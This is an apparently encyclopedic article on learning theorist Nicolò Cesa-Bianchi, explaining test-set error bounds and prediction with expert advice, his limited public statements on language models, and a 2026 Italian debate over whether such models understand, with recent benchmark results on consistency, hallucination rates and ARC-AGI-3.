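# Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi on what large language models can and cannot do

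## Cesa-Bianchi's work and what learning theory can guarantee

Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi is an Italian computer scientist and professor at the University of Milan. He works on the theory of machine learning, the mathematics of programs that find rules from examples instead of following rules a person wrote. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the public argument about such programs has concerned large language models. These are neural networks, formulas with very many adjustable values called parameters, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. People disagree over whether the models understand what they write and how much trust a good test score deserves. Learning theory has exact results about test scores, and Cesa-Bianchi's books and lecture notes contain the main ones. It has no theorem about understanding because of the way it defines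 its terms.

### Career and research

Cesa-Bianchi took his doctorate at Milan in 1993 and has been a full professor there since 2002, according to the curriculum vitae he gave to the Accademia dei Lincei, Italy's national academy of sciences (Cesa-Bianchi, 2024). He was president of the Association for Computational Learning from 2006 to 2009 and co-chaired NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2018. The academy elected him in 2023, according to its profile page, *Cesa-Bianchi, Nicolò*.

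According to his homepage, Cesa-Bianchi sits on the board of ELLIS, a pan-European network of AI researchers, and co-directs its Milan unit. His curriculum vitae lists him as local principal investigator on two European projects, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), with a grant running from 2022 to 2025, and the European Lighthouse of AI for Sustainability (ELIAS), with a grant running from 2023 to 2027.

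Two monographs outline his research. One of them, *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), covers online learning, in which a program repeatedly makes a prediction, sees the outcome and adjusts. Cesa-Bianchi and his co-author, Gábor Lugosi, allow the outcomes to come from any mechanism, including an opponent who reacts to the program's predictions. Classical statistics would instead start by assuming that a stable random process produces the outcomes.

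The other monograph, which he wrote with Sébastien Bubeck in 2012, is *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. A "bandit" is a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of them sees only the payoff of the machine he plays, so he has to split his coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines he knows little about. A website that shows a reader one article has the same problem, because there is no way to observe whether the reader would have clicked on the others. ELLIS's *Meet the Board* (2026), the page for a short video interview with him, mentions recommender systems and online auctions as applications.

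He has kept to these subjects. The University of Milan's catalogue page for him, *CESA BIANCHI, NICOLO' ANTONIO*, lists his papers from 2024 to 2026. Nearly all the titles concern bandits, regret or the conditions under which learning is possible, and none mentions language models.

### Training a large language model

In *Introduction*, the opening handout of his machine learning course, Cesa-Bianchi (2026) describes modern generative AI as a hybrid of three kinds of learning, which developers apply one after another.

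Pre-training comes first and uses most of the text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The correct next token is already in the text, so nobody has to annotate anything, and the handout therefore classes this stage as unsupervised or self-supervised. The usual penalty is the logarithmic loss, ln(1/p), where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. An optimisation procedure then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection of text.

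The next stage is instruction tuning. Developers pair requests with good answers and train the network on them, so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing it. This is supervised learning, because each example includes its answer. The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, some procedure scores them (using raters' preferences, say, or an automatic check of a sum), and training makes the high-scoring kind of answer more probable. According to the handout, the purpose of this stage is alignment, which means bringing the model's behaviour into line with what people want from it.

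### What a test score guarantees

The standard way to evaluate a trained model is with a test set, a collection of questions with known answers that played no part in training. Cesa-Bianchi's handout defines the test error as the average loss over this set and uses it to estimate average performance on typical real-world data. For right-or-wrong questions, the loss is 0 or 1, and the measured accuracy is one minus the test error. The true accuracy is the share of questions the model would get right across the entire source from which the examiner drew the test.

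How far apart can the two be? For m independent questions, and any δ between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

|true accuracy − measured accuracy| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove in the appendix of their book. For an average of m independent quantities between 0 and 1, the chance that the average exceeds its expected value by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). The same limit applies to the chance that it falls short by more than ε. Adding the two limits, setting the sum equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

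With 1,000 questions and δ = 0.05, ln(2/0.05) is about 3.69. Dividing by 2,000 gives 0.00184, and the square root is 0.043. The examiner can therefore say with 95% confidence that a model that scores 80% has a true accuracy between roughly 75.7% and 84.3%. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so it is the same for a two-line formula and the largest language model, provided the model is fixed before the test. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, and a margin of one percentage point takes about 18,400.

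Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, a model that is right about half the time. Bernstein's inequality, also in the appendix, uses the variance and gives a narrower margin when accuracy is high. For a model whose true accuracy is 97%, the margin on 1,000 questions shrinks from 4.3 percentage points to about 1.6. An examiner does not know the true accuracy beforehand, but some versions of Bernstein's inequality use the measured variance instead. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, covers one of them, the empirical Bernstein inequality.

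Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers score and compare models, add a further difficulty, because testing 100 models on the same 1,000 questions gives 100 chances for a misleading score. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the scores is misleading is at most the sum of the 100 separate probabilities. To keep that sum at 0.05, each model gets a δ of 0.0005, which widens the margin to about 6.4 points for all 100 at once. The increase is mild for a hundredfold rise in the number of models because the margin depends on that number only through a logarithm.

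The margin of error doubles when the test is used to pick the best model. The top model's score may be 6.4 points too high while the best model's score is 6.4 points too low, so the winner could in principle be almost 13 points worse than the best. Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Hyperparameter tuning and risk estimates*, derives this doubled margin for a developer who tries many settings of a learning algorithm and keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out data. The actual gap between the winner and the best model will usually be much smaller, and comparing two models question by question can show which is better when the general bound cannot. Still, a lead of one or two points on a test of this size does not by itself establish which model is better.

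These guarantees require the test questions to be independent draws from the same source as the future questions that people care about. If a test has 100 passages with ten questions each, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss all ten, the questions are not independent, and their effective number is nearer 100 than 1,000. A score on school examinations carries no guarantee for legal advice, however many questions there were, because the questions come from a different source.

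The questions must also be absent from the training data. Cesa-Bianchi's introductory handout shows why with a toy example. Five data points each have one of two labels, so there are 32 possible labelings, and the learning algorithm may choose any of them. It is given the labels of three points. Four labelings fit those three, but only one of the four is also right on the other two points, and nothing in the training data distinguishes it. An algorithm can therefore be right on every training example and still fail on the rest, which the handout calls overfitting. It is hard to check that the questions are absent from a language model's training data, which may include web pages that contain the test and its answers. A related problem arises when developers adjust a model after seeing its score and then rerun the same test. The model then depends on the questions, so the simple bound no longer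 applies.

The assumption that examples are independent also fits the models' own training rather loosely. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) starts from the observation that developers do not train a modern language model once on a fixed collection of independent examples and then use it in isolation. The paper instead uses online learning, the subject of Cesa-Bianchi's first book.

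### Prediction with expert advice

The central problem of that book is prediction with expert advice. An "expert" is any source of predictions, such as a person, a formula or another program. In every round, the learner receives predictions from N experts. Its goal is to do nearly as well as the best of them, without knowing in advance which one that will be.

There is an easy special case. Suppose the outcomes are yes or no and one expert never errs. The learner follows the majority and, after each round, strikes off every expert who was wrong. Whenever the learner errs, at least half of the remaining experts erred too and drop out, so with N experts the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes. With ten experts that means three. When no expert is perfect, striking one off for a single mistake is too harsh, and the learner lowers its influence instead. The exponentially weighted forecaster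 does so as follows:

1. Every expert starts with weight 1.
2. In each round the experts announce their predictions, and the learner predicts the weighted average.
3. The outcome arrives, and the learner and every expert incur a loss between 0 and 1.
4. The learner multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a positive number that sets the speed of adjustment.

Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi bound it by tracking the sum of all the weights. On one side, a large loss for the learner forces this sum down: in each round its logarithm falls by at least η times the learner's loss, less a small correction of η²/8. On the other side, the sum can never drop below the weight of the best expert alone, which is e^(−η × that expert's total loss). Putting the two facts together gives, after T rounds,

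regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

A small η makes the first term large because the learner is slow to abandon bad experts, while a large η increases the second because the learner overreacts to single rounds. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √((T/2) ln N). The η²/8 correction comes from Hoeffding's lemma, which is the main technical step in both this guarantee and the test-set margin.

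With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043. An expert that is completely wrong in one round loses about 4% of its weight, and one that is completely wrong a hundred times keeps just over 1%. The total regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 a round, so if the best expert averages a loss of 0.20, the learner averages at most 0.211. With 1,000 experts, the bound on total regret rises only to about 186. A learner that does not know T in advance can lower η over time, which gives a bound of about 215 for ten experts. The book also shows that, for losses of this general kind, nobody can improve on the bound for known T.

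The averaging step needs a convex loss, meaning that the loss of an averaged prediction never exceeds the average of the losses. When the learner must answer yes or no, it cannot give an average, but it can choose at random with probabilities that depend on the weights. The guarantee then applies to its expected number of mistakes. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues analysed this binary problem in the same worst-case setting, with no assumption about how the sequence arises.

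The test-set bound lacks that freedom from assumptions. However, regret is a relative measure, so if all ten experts are poor, the learner will be poor as well, even though its regret may be close to zero.

Predicting the next token is, in one respect, a case of the same game. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2001), in *Worst-Case Bounds for the Logarithmic Loss of Predictors*, studied sequential prediction under the logarithmic loss, which is the loss used in pre-training. That loss has no upper limit, so the √((T/2) ln N) bound does not carry over directly, but there is a better bound for a finite set of experts. A forecaster that averages the probabilities N experts give to whole sequences always assigns the actual sequence at least 1/N of the probability the best expert gave it. Its regret is therefore at most ln N, about 2.3 for ten experts, however long the text.

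The resemblance has limits. *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) treats next-token prediction as an online problem but notes that the fully online setting is unusual for language models, because it presumes no prior training. A model in use has normally finished training, and its parameters stay fixed while it generates text, so the regret bound does not guarantee the quality of a chatbot's answers. Researchers are extending the theory toward such models. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* studies how the difficulty of learning grows with the number of steps a model generates before its answer, and how much it helps to show the learner the intermediate steps during training.

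### Prediction error and understanding

Both guarantees start from a loss function, which depends only on the prediction and the outcome, not on how the system arrived at its prediction. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's theorems hold even if an expert is "a black box of unknown computational power".

Two programs could multiply three-digit numbers, one by looking up the answer in a table of all 810,000 products and the other by long multiplication. Both would score 100% on any test of three-digit products, with the same margin of error. Most people would say that only the second has anything like a grasp of multiplication, and four-digit problems would immediately reveal the difference. But the three-digit test guarantees nothing about four-digit problems, because they come from a different source of questions.

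If understanding is defined as low error over a wide enough range of questions, the test-set bound applies to it, for whatever range the examiner can sample. But that definition has to come from outside the theory, and many people reject it. Some think understanding requires an internal model of the world, or some contact with the things that words refer to, and the loss measures neither. The theorems don't show that language models lack these properties either, since a system that predicts words may or may not have them. These points follow from the definitions and are not Cesa-Bianchi's comments on language models.

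Learning theory measures predictions against labels, so truth matters only as far as the labels record it. In his introductory handout, Cesa-Bianchi distinguishes labels that record an objective fact, such as a share's closing price, from those that record an annotator's opinion, such as a film's genre. Test accuracy on film genres therefore measures agreement with the annotators. In pre-training, the next token in the text serves as the label, so a network can lower its loss by giving high probability to a falsehood that many people have written down.

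## What Cesa-Bianchi has said in public about language models

The few public statements by Cesa-Bianchi about language models that have turned up don't give his opinion on what the models do well, whether they understand what they write, or how far to trust claims about them. His course handout explains how developers train the models, but not what the trained models can do. The most promising source is a short video interview from February 2026, in which he answers questions on three related debates. He also coordinated the Italian working group behind a statement on AI by the science academies of the G7 countries. Radio programmes, podcasts and festival talks may contain more.

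### The ELLIS interview

ELLIS published the interview on 9 February 2026. In a series of rapid-fire questions, the interviewer asked him whether the field needs more data or better algorithms, whether systems should be end-to-end or modular, and whether progress depends on breakthroughs or steady scaling. ELLIS's written summary lists these questions, but his answers are only in the video, and no transcript has turned up. The summary mentions his perspective on "modular architectures" but not whether he favors them.

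ELLIS quotes only one of his opinions, about the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. Cesa-Bianchi calls it "a wonderful introduction to the foundations of machine learning" and uses it as the main text for his course.

All three debates are familiar in machine learning. The usual arguments show why the questions mattered, but they are not evidence of how Cesa-Bianchi answered them.

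### More data or better algorithms

The textbook he recommends frames the first question by splitting a trained program's error into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best rule the algorithm can choose. The estimation error is the extra error that comes from choosing based on a limited sample. More data reduces only the estimation error. If an algorithm can only draw straight lines and the true relationship is a curve, a million more points will not help much.

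Suppose a program gets 12% of new cases wrong, with 5 points due to approximation and 7 to estimation. In many standard bounds, the estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. At that rate, a hundred times as much data would cut the estimation error to 0.7 points and the total to 5.7%, but no amount of data would bring the total below 5%. An algorithm with a more suitable set of rules to choose from could go below 5%.

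This theory fits language models imperfectly. In its simplest version, a richer set of rules needs more examples, yet very large networks that could memorise much of their training data often do well on new cases. Theorists still disagree about why. The supply of examples is also limited, because developers have already used much of the good text on the public web.

The two options also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own scored answers, so the algorithm generates new data. In the bandit problems that Cesa-Bianchi studies, the algorithm's choices also determine what data it gets. A gambler who tries every machine for a fixed opening period and then sticks with the apparent winner can have regret that grows as T^(2/3), where T is the number of plays. Algorithms that keep adjusting reduce this to roughly √T. Over a million plays, ignoring constants, that means regret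 of 1,000 instead of 10,000. A better algorithm can therefore substitute for a lot of data in that setting, but it doesn't follow that he thinks the same about language models.

### End-to-end or modular systems

An end-to-end system is one network, trained as a whole on the final task. A modular system has separate parts with distinct jobs. A modular interpreter for spoken Italian, for example, could have one part that turns speech into text, a second that translates the text and a third that reads the translation aloud.

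Errors accumulate in such a chain. If each of the three parts is right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right only about 86% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result. The chain also loses information between the parts, such as the speaker's tone of voice, which the transcript leaves out. End-to-end training partly avoids both problems because it adjusts everything together to reduce the error in the final output. But it needs examples of the whole task, and it produces no intermediate transcript for a person to inspect.

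Modular systems are easier to check and repair because an engineer can test each part separately and replace a bad translator without changing the rest. But those tests can mislead, since a translator that scores 95% on clean transcripts may do worse on transcripts full of the first part's mistakes.

Current chatbots usually combine a central network, which developers train end to end, with a search engine, a calculator or a program that runs code. The calculator gets four-digit multiplication right every time, so the remaining risk is that the network enters the wrong sum or doesn't use the calculator. The practical disagreement is therefore about how much to leave to the network. That choice also affects trust, because a user can check an answer against a document that a search tool retrieved, but the network alone provides nothing to check against.

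### Breakthroughs or steady scaling

Scaling means improving models with more data, computing power and parameters. The case for it is that a model's prediction loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as developers increase all three together. Part of the loss is unavoidable, since nobody can be certain of the next word in most sentences. Suppose the avoidable part is proportional to D^(−0.3), where D is the amount of training text and the other resources grow to match. Ten times as much text then roughly halves the avoidable loss, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5, and halving it three times takes about a thousand times as much text.

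Supporters of scaling point out that a developer can use that curve to forecast a large model's loss from small models before paying to train it, which is rare in research. Sceptics reply that each halving of the loss costs far more than the last. Forecasting the loss is also different from forecasting abilities, because a small drop in loss might bring a new skill in arithmetic or no change that a user would notice.

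New ideas and scaling are also hard to separate historically. The transformer, the network design behind most large language models, was a new idea in 2017. It was valuable largely because it let developers train on all the tokens of a passage in parallel, which made scaling practical.

Whether progress needs new ideas or only steady scaling also affects who can take part in the research. Il Sole 24 Ore, reporting on a proposal for a European AI centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, describes computing power and large language models as concentrated in the United States and China. It adds that Europe contributes to basic research but struggles to keep its researchers. University groups without huge computing budgets will have little influence on the leading models if scaling is enough, but they have a better chance if new ideas are needed.

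### The G7 academies' statement

In his autumn 2023 address *Un grande prestito nazionale per la ricerca*, Roberto Antonelli, president of the Accademia dei Lincei, named Cesa-Bianchi as coordinator of the academy's working group on artificial intelligence. The group had prepared a document that the Lincei had just sent to the other G7 academies. The final text, the G7 Science Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Society*, appeared on 12 April 2024.

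This is the closest thing found to a position on trust, but it is weak evidence of his own view. The presidents of eight academies signed the final text, and he was not a signatory. The preparatory document has not been found, so it is impossible to tell which sentences came from his group and which the other academies added or changed.

The academies write about generative AI and "large-scale AI systems", without using the term "large language model". They see great potential for generative AI in software development and in creating content. They do not discuss whether such systems understand anything. Most of what they recommend concerns evidence and responsibility:

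- Independent bodies should ideally test systems and monitor them after release.
- The law should require documentation that tells users what a system can do, where it fails and which uses suit it.
- Developers should have to show that their systems do not cross limits set by society.
- Education should explain what AI can do and "debunk myths" about it.

The academies' most demanding recommendation is that, as systems become more capable and harder to control, developers should have to provide "formal safety guarantees" before deployment. They do not define "formal". In computer science the word usually refers to a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Such a specification is hard to write for a language model, because nobody has a precise definition of a harmful answer.

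A statistical guarantee is easier to obtain but weaker. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 requests, an examiner needs about 30,000 independent test requests with no failures. Even then, the result would not cover people who search for requests that make the model fail.

The academies also say it is critical that the data behind AI models be traceable. Traceable data would let an outside examiner check whether a model had been trained on the test questions.

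### A conference in 2025 and a conversation in 2021

On 25 February 2025 the Lincei and Gruppo 2003, an association of Italian scientists, held a conference in Rome on AI and the future of research. The programme, Gruppo 2003's *L'Intelligenza artificiale e il futuro della ricerca* (2025), lists Cesa-Bianchi as one of three people presenting the morning session on AI's impact on research. Other people gave the session's talks, which covered the hard sciences, weather forecasting and the life sciences. The programme gives no title for any remarks by him, and no record of what he said has turned up. He was not on the afternoon's discussion panel.

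Cesa-Bianchi's only known interview from before ChatGPT is with Chiara Sabelli. Science in the net published it as *La sfida dell'IA per l'Italia* ("The challenge of AI for Italy") on 17 December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released the chatbot. The site's revision history confirms the date and title but does not include his answers, and the text of the interview has not been found. His 2026 answers therefore cannot be compared with an earlier position, and there is no evidence on whether ChatGPT changed his mind.

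## Tests of current models and the Italian dispute over understanding

Language models have improved a great deal since Cesa-Bianchi's interview in February 2026. Three tests from this year show different ways a headline score can mislead. Italian computer scientists have been arguing in public over whether the models understand anything, and the test results are relevant to some of their claims.

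### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (November 2026) introduced a test of 544 questions that people find easy. Some questions are in plain text and others are about an image, and the team made about a fifth of them public. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes each family as one original question plus three variants with different wording, objects or layout.

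The researchers tested 18 models. The best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries. When a model had to succeed consistently, across repeated tries and closely related variants, those five averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Weaker models' scores dropped much more. Each of 12 representative models succeeded at least once on 98.5% or more of the families of variants, but the least consistent model was reliably right on only 18.6% of them.

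Independent errors would explain much of the leading models' drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four questions in a row right about 88.5% of the time. If its errors all fell in the same few families, it would score about 97% on both measures. The actual average is close to 88.5%, so the mistakes seem to be scattered over many families, which makes them hard for a user to anticipate. However, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text.

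These percentages don't estimate accuracy on easy questions in general, because the researchers selected the original questions for being simple, relatable and surprising when a leading model fails. That selection may over-represent the models' weak spots, and the test-set bound applies only to questions from the same source. *HumanSightBench* (2026) takes a different approach to the visual problem. Its developers wrote 2,876 short-answer questions in seven categories and set out to establish, without reference to how models perform, that people can solve them. They too found consistent weaknesses in the models, so the exam's way of choosing questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They add that a failure shows a gap in ability but not its cause.

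### Guessing and declining

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience that measures what a model does when it doesn't know an answer, which an accuracy score leaves out. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of the questions it failed to answer correctly that it answered falsely instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October figures, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

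Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, so both have an accuracy of 60%. One answers 59% of the remaining 400 questions wrongly, making 236 false statements, while the other answers 4% of them wrongly, making 16. Ranking models by accuracy encourages guessing, because a lucky guess earns a point and "I don't know" never does.

The hallucination rate can also mislead on its own, so a user needs to know what share of the answers the model knows as well. A model that knows 90% of the answers and has a hallucination rate of 50% makes 50 false statements per 1,000 questions, while one that knows 30% and has a rate of 10% makes 70.

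Enrico Nardelli, professor of computer science at the University of Rome Tor Vergata, put the hallucination rate of generative AI as a whole at 15% to 25% in *Four reasons to scale back expectations for generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and called that unacceptable for most consequential decisions. He also argued that the systems cannot correct themselves through experience, as a new employee would, because they learn statistically how often words appear near one another. His figure and the firm's may not measure the same thing, so they are hard to compare. But a spread from 4% to 59% means that no single rate describes all language models, and it suggests that developers have some control over how often a model guesses.

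### The setup behind a score

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, a result that ARC Prize verified and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%.

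Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup, almost nine points lower. Astra's 100% is a real result, but it belongs to the model together with the software around it, so the 21-point lead over Fable is not a like-for-like comparison.

The rise from under 1% in eight months also shows that evidence of what models cannot do can quickly go out of date. In his February essay, Nardelli cited the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance jobs. The leading systems had successfully completed only 2.5% of the work. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. That is still a minority of the jobs, but the earlier figure no longer supports an argument about current models.

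None of these results confirms or refutes Cesa-Bianchi, because none of his known dated statements predicts what language models can do.

### The open letter

In May 2026 Nardelli and Walter Quattrociocchi, professor of data science at Sapienza University of Rome, presented an open letter, *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* ("A realistic view of artificial intelligence"), to Italy's Chamber of Deputies. According to *Understanding AI, without illusions* (2026), a summary by the Italian digital-education foundation Fondazione Mondo Digitale, the letter describes generative systems as statistical models that produce plausible answers but do not understand in the human sense and have no mechanism of their own for checking whether their output is true. The letter calls on academics to help explain this to the public.

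Whether Cesa-Bianchi signed it is unconfirmed. The dispute that followed is the debate around him and no guide to his own view.

The Italian dispute took place largely on the mailing list of Nexa, a research centre on the internet and society in Turin, after De Martin (2026) posted a link to the letter on 7 May in *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*. Giuseppe Attardi, a computer scientist who works on language processing, refused to sign. Attardi (2026) objected in *Re: Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* that nobody knows what understanding "in the human sense" is, so it makes little sense to deny that a system has it. He added that the question is irrelevant because what counts is whether the models can do the tasks people give them.

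The first objection is strong if the letter is read as a scientific finding. If no observation could show that a model understands, then no observation supports the claim that it doesn't. But people use many words sensibly without a definition. Biologists still argue over what counts as alive, yet everyone agrees that a stone isn't. And if the lack of a definition makes the letter's denial meaningless, the same applies to Attardi's own claim, written the same day, that the literature models train on is rich enough for AI to understand the structure of the world.

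Nardelli answered that a simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet. He wrote that a verbal description can be enough in mathematics, but the rest of science has to be checked against reality, and someone who has read every novel without ever feeling love or hate understands nothing of the world. In a further reply in the same thread, Attardi (2026) wrote that nobody expects a model to be identical to the things it deals with. Some simulations do produce the real thing, as when a simulated calculator gives real sums. The disagreement is over whether this is also true of understanding, and the hurricane example assumes that it isn't. The example is more persuasive about emotions, where Nardelli's practical worry is chatbots that act as therapists.

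By 10 May 2026 the argument had narrowed to what to call the lists of numbers with which a network represents words. Attardi had described them as capturing the words' sense. In his reply that day, Nardelli declined to define the human sense of words, which he thought would be difficult if not impossible to do. But he objected to using the same name for a mechanism that nobody has shown to exist in people. He wrote that one could call the numbers an attempt to model the sense of words, but not the sense itself. This is a fair point about language and doesn't need a definition, but it is much weaker than the letter's claim. Nardelli had asked his critics for broad, robust experimental evidence, and without some definition they cannot know which experiment would satisfy him.

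Giacomo Tesio, another member of the list, did define the meaning of a message as the subjective experience that its author expects to produce in readers' minds. He argues that a language model has no subjective experience, so its output has no meaning. The conclusion follows, but only because Tesio assumes that the model has no experience, and no test result could count against it.

### Recombination and new results

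The letter's promoters also make a claim that is easier to test, that the models are very powerful at reorganising information already present in their data. Attardi offered counterexamples: proofs of unsolved mathematical problems, results in theoretical physics, and an article in which the computer scientist Donald Knuth recounts how Anthropic's Claude solved a problem. Nardelli dismissed the evidence as a YouTube video and an opinion piece by a revered figure. Attardi replied on 9 May 2026 that Knuth's article analyses the model's procedure, a series of explorations, and that a single counterexample is enough. The next day Nardelli was still asking for the links.

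Attardi is right about the logic. One clear exception refutes the claim that models can only reorganise what they were given, whereas a claim about how often they succeed would need broad evidence. A mathematical solution also isn't an opinion, whoever reports it, because anyone with the training can check it.

The case became stronger in November 2026, when AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Kelly and colleagues list a formalization of the generalized hypothesis among the recent gains of language models. It is written in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Anyone who holds that models only recombine their data has to explain such a result. Nardelli attributes the models' success in professional exams largely to memorised test material. Memorisation is a serious possibility for an exam whose answers are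 online, but a model could not have memorised a proof that did not yet exist.

A defender of the letter could reply that every proof recombines known axioms and methods. The claim holds in that loose sense, but it also applies to mathematicians, so it no longer distinguishes them from the models.

### The network and the product

Guido Vetere, who also declined to sign, attacked the letter's claim that the systems lack direct access to the world and any independent means of verification. In the discussion on the list, he proposed testing this by asking Claude what the weather in Paris will be tomorrow. The training text contains no statistics about tomorrow, but the software around the network recognises the type of request, calls a weather service and passes the forecast to the network, which words the answer. Nardelli had argued that such products are built on language models, so whatever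 they produce comes from language models. Vetere compared this to saying that cars are wheels because they move on wheels.

Vetere is right about products with such tools, and the 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much the surrounding setup can matter. But his example is weak evidence that the network understands. The answer's truth comes from the weather service, as Vetere himself says, and the network could still misreport the forecast.

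A model's internal activity gives more direct evidence about whether it understands than test scores do, since scores depend only on its answers. Attardi pointed to work at Anthropic in which one model translates another's internal activity into readable text, and a further model tries to reconstruct the activity from that text. If the reconstruction is close, the text has captured much of the original activity. In one example, a model writing a rhymed poem had chosen a rhyming word well before reaching the end of the line. It still produced one token at a time, but calling it a next-token predictor leaves out this planning.

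Tesio replied that anyone who runs the model can compute its output exactly, and that studying the model's activity explains how it produced an answer but never what the answer means. The first point doesn't rule out planning, because a process can be exactly computable and still involve planning, as in a chess program. The second point again depends on his definition of meaning.

### Deciding without understanding

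In 2024 the physicist Marc Mézard, of Bocconi University in Milan, took the position that a model can decide as well as a person without having understood the world. This avoids much of the dispute because it combines the letter's denial that models understand with Attardi's view that performance is what counts in practice. It also fits learning theory, in which a lookup table and long multiplication can get the same score.

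Inferring one skill from another is much riskier with language models than with people. When a person multiplies three-digit numbers correctly, an examiner can usually expect them to manage four-digit numbers, because people who can do one have generally grasped the method. Kelly and colleagues note that models at the frontier of mathematics still fail at tasks people consider routine, whereas a mathematician who could not reliably count coffee mugs would be very unusual. If Mézard is right, an employer or a hospital can trust a model's decisions without settling whether it understands, but only for the kinds of decision on which someone has tested it.
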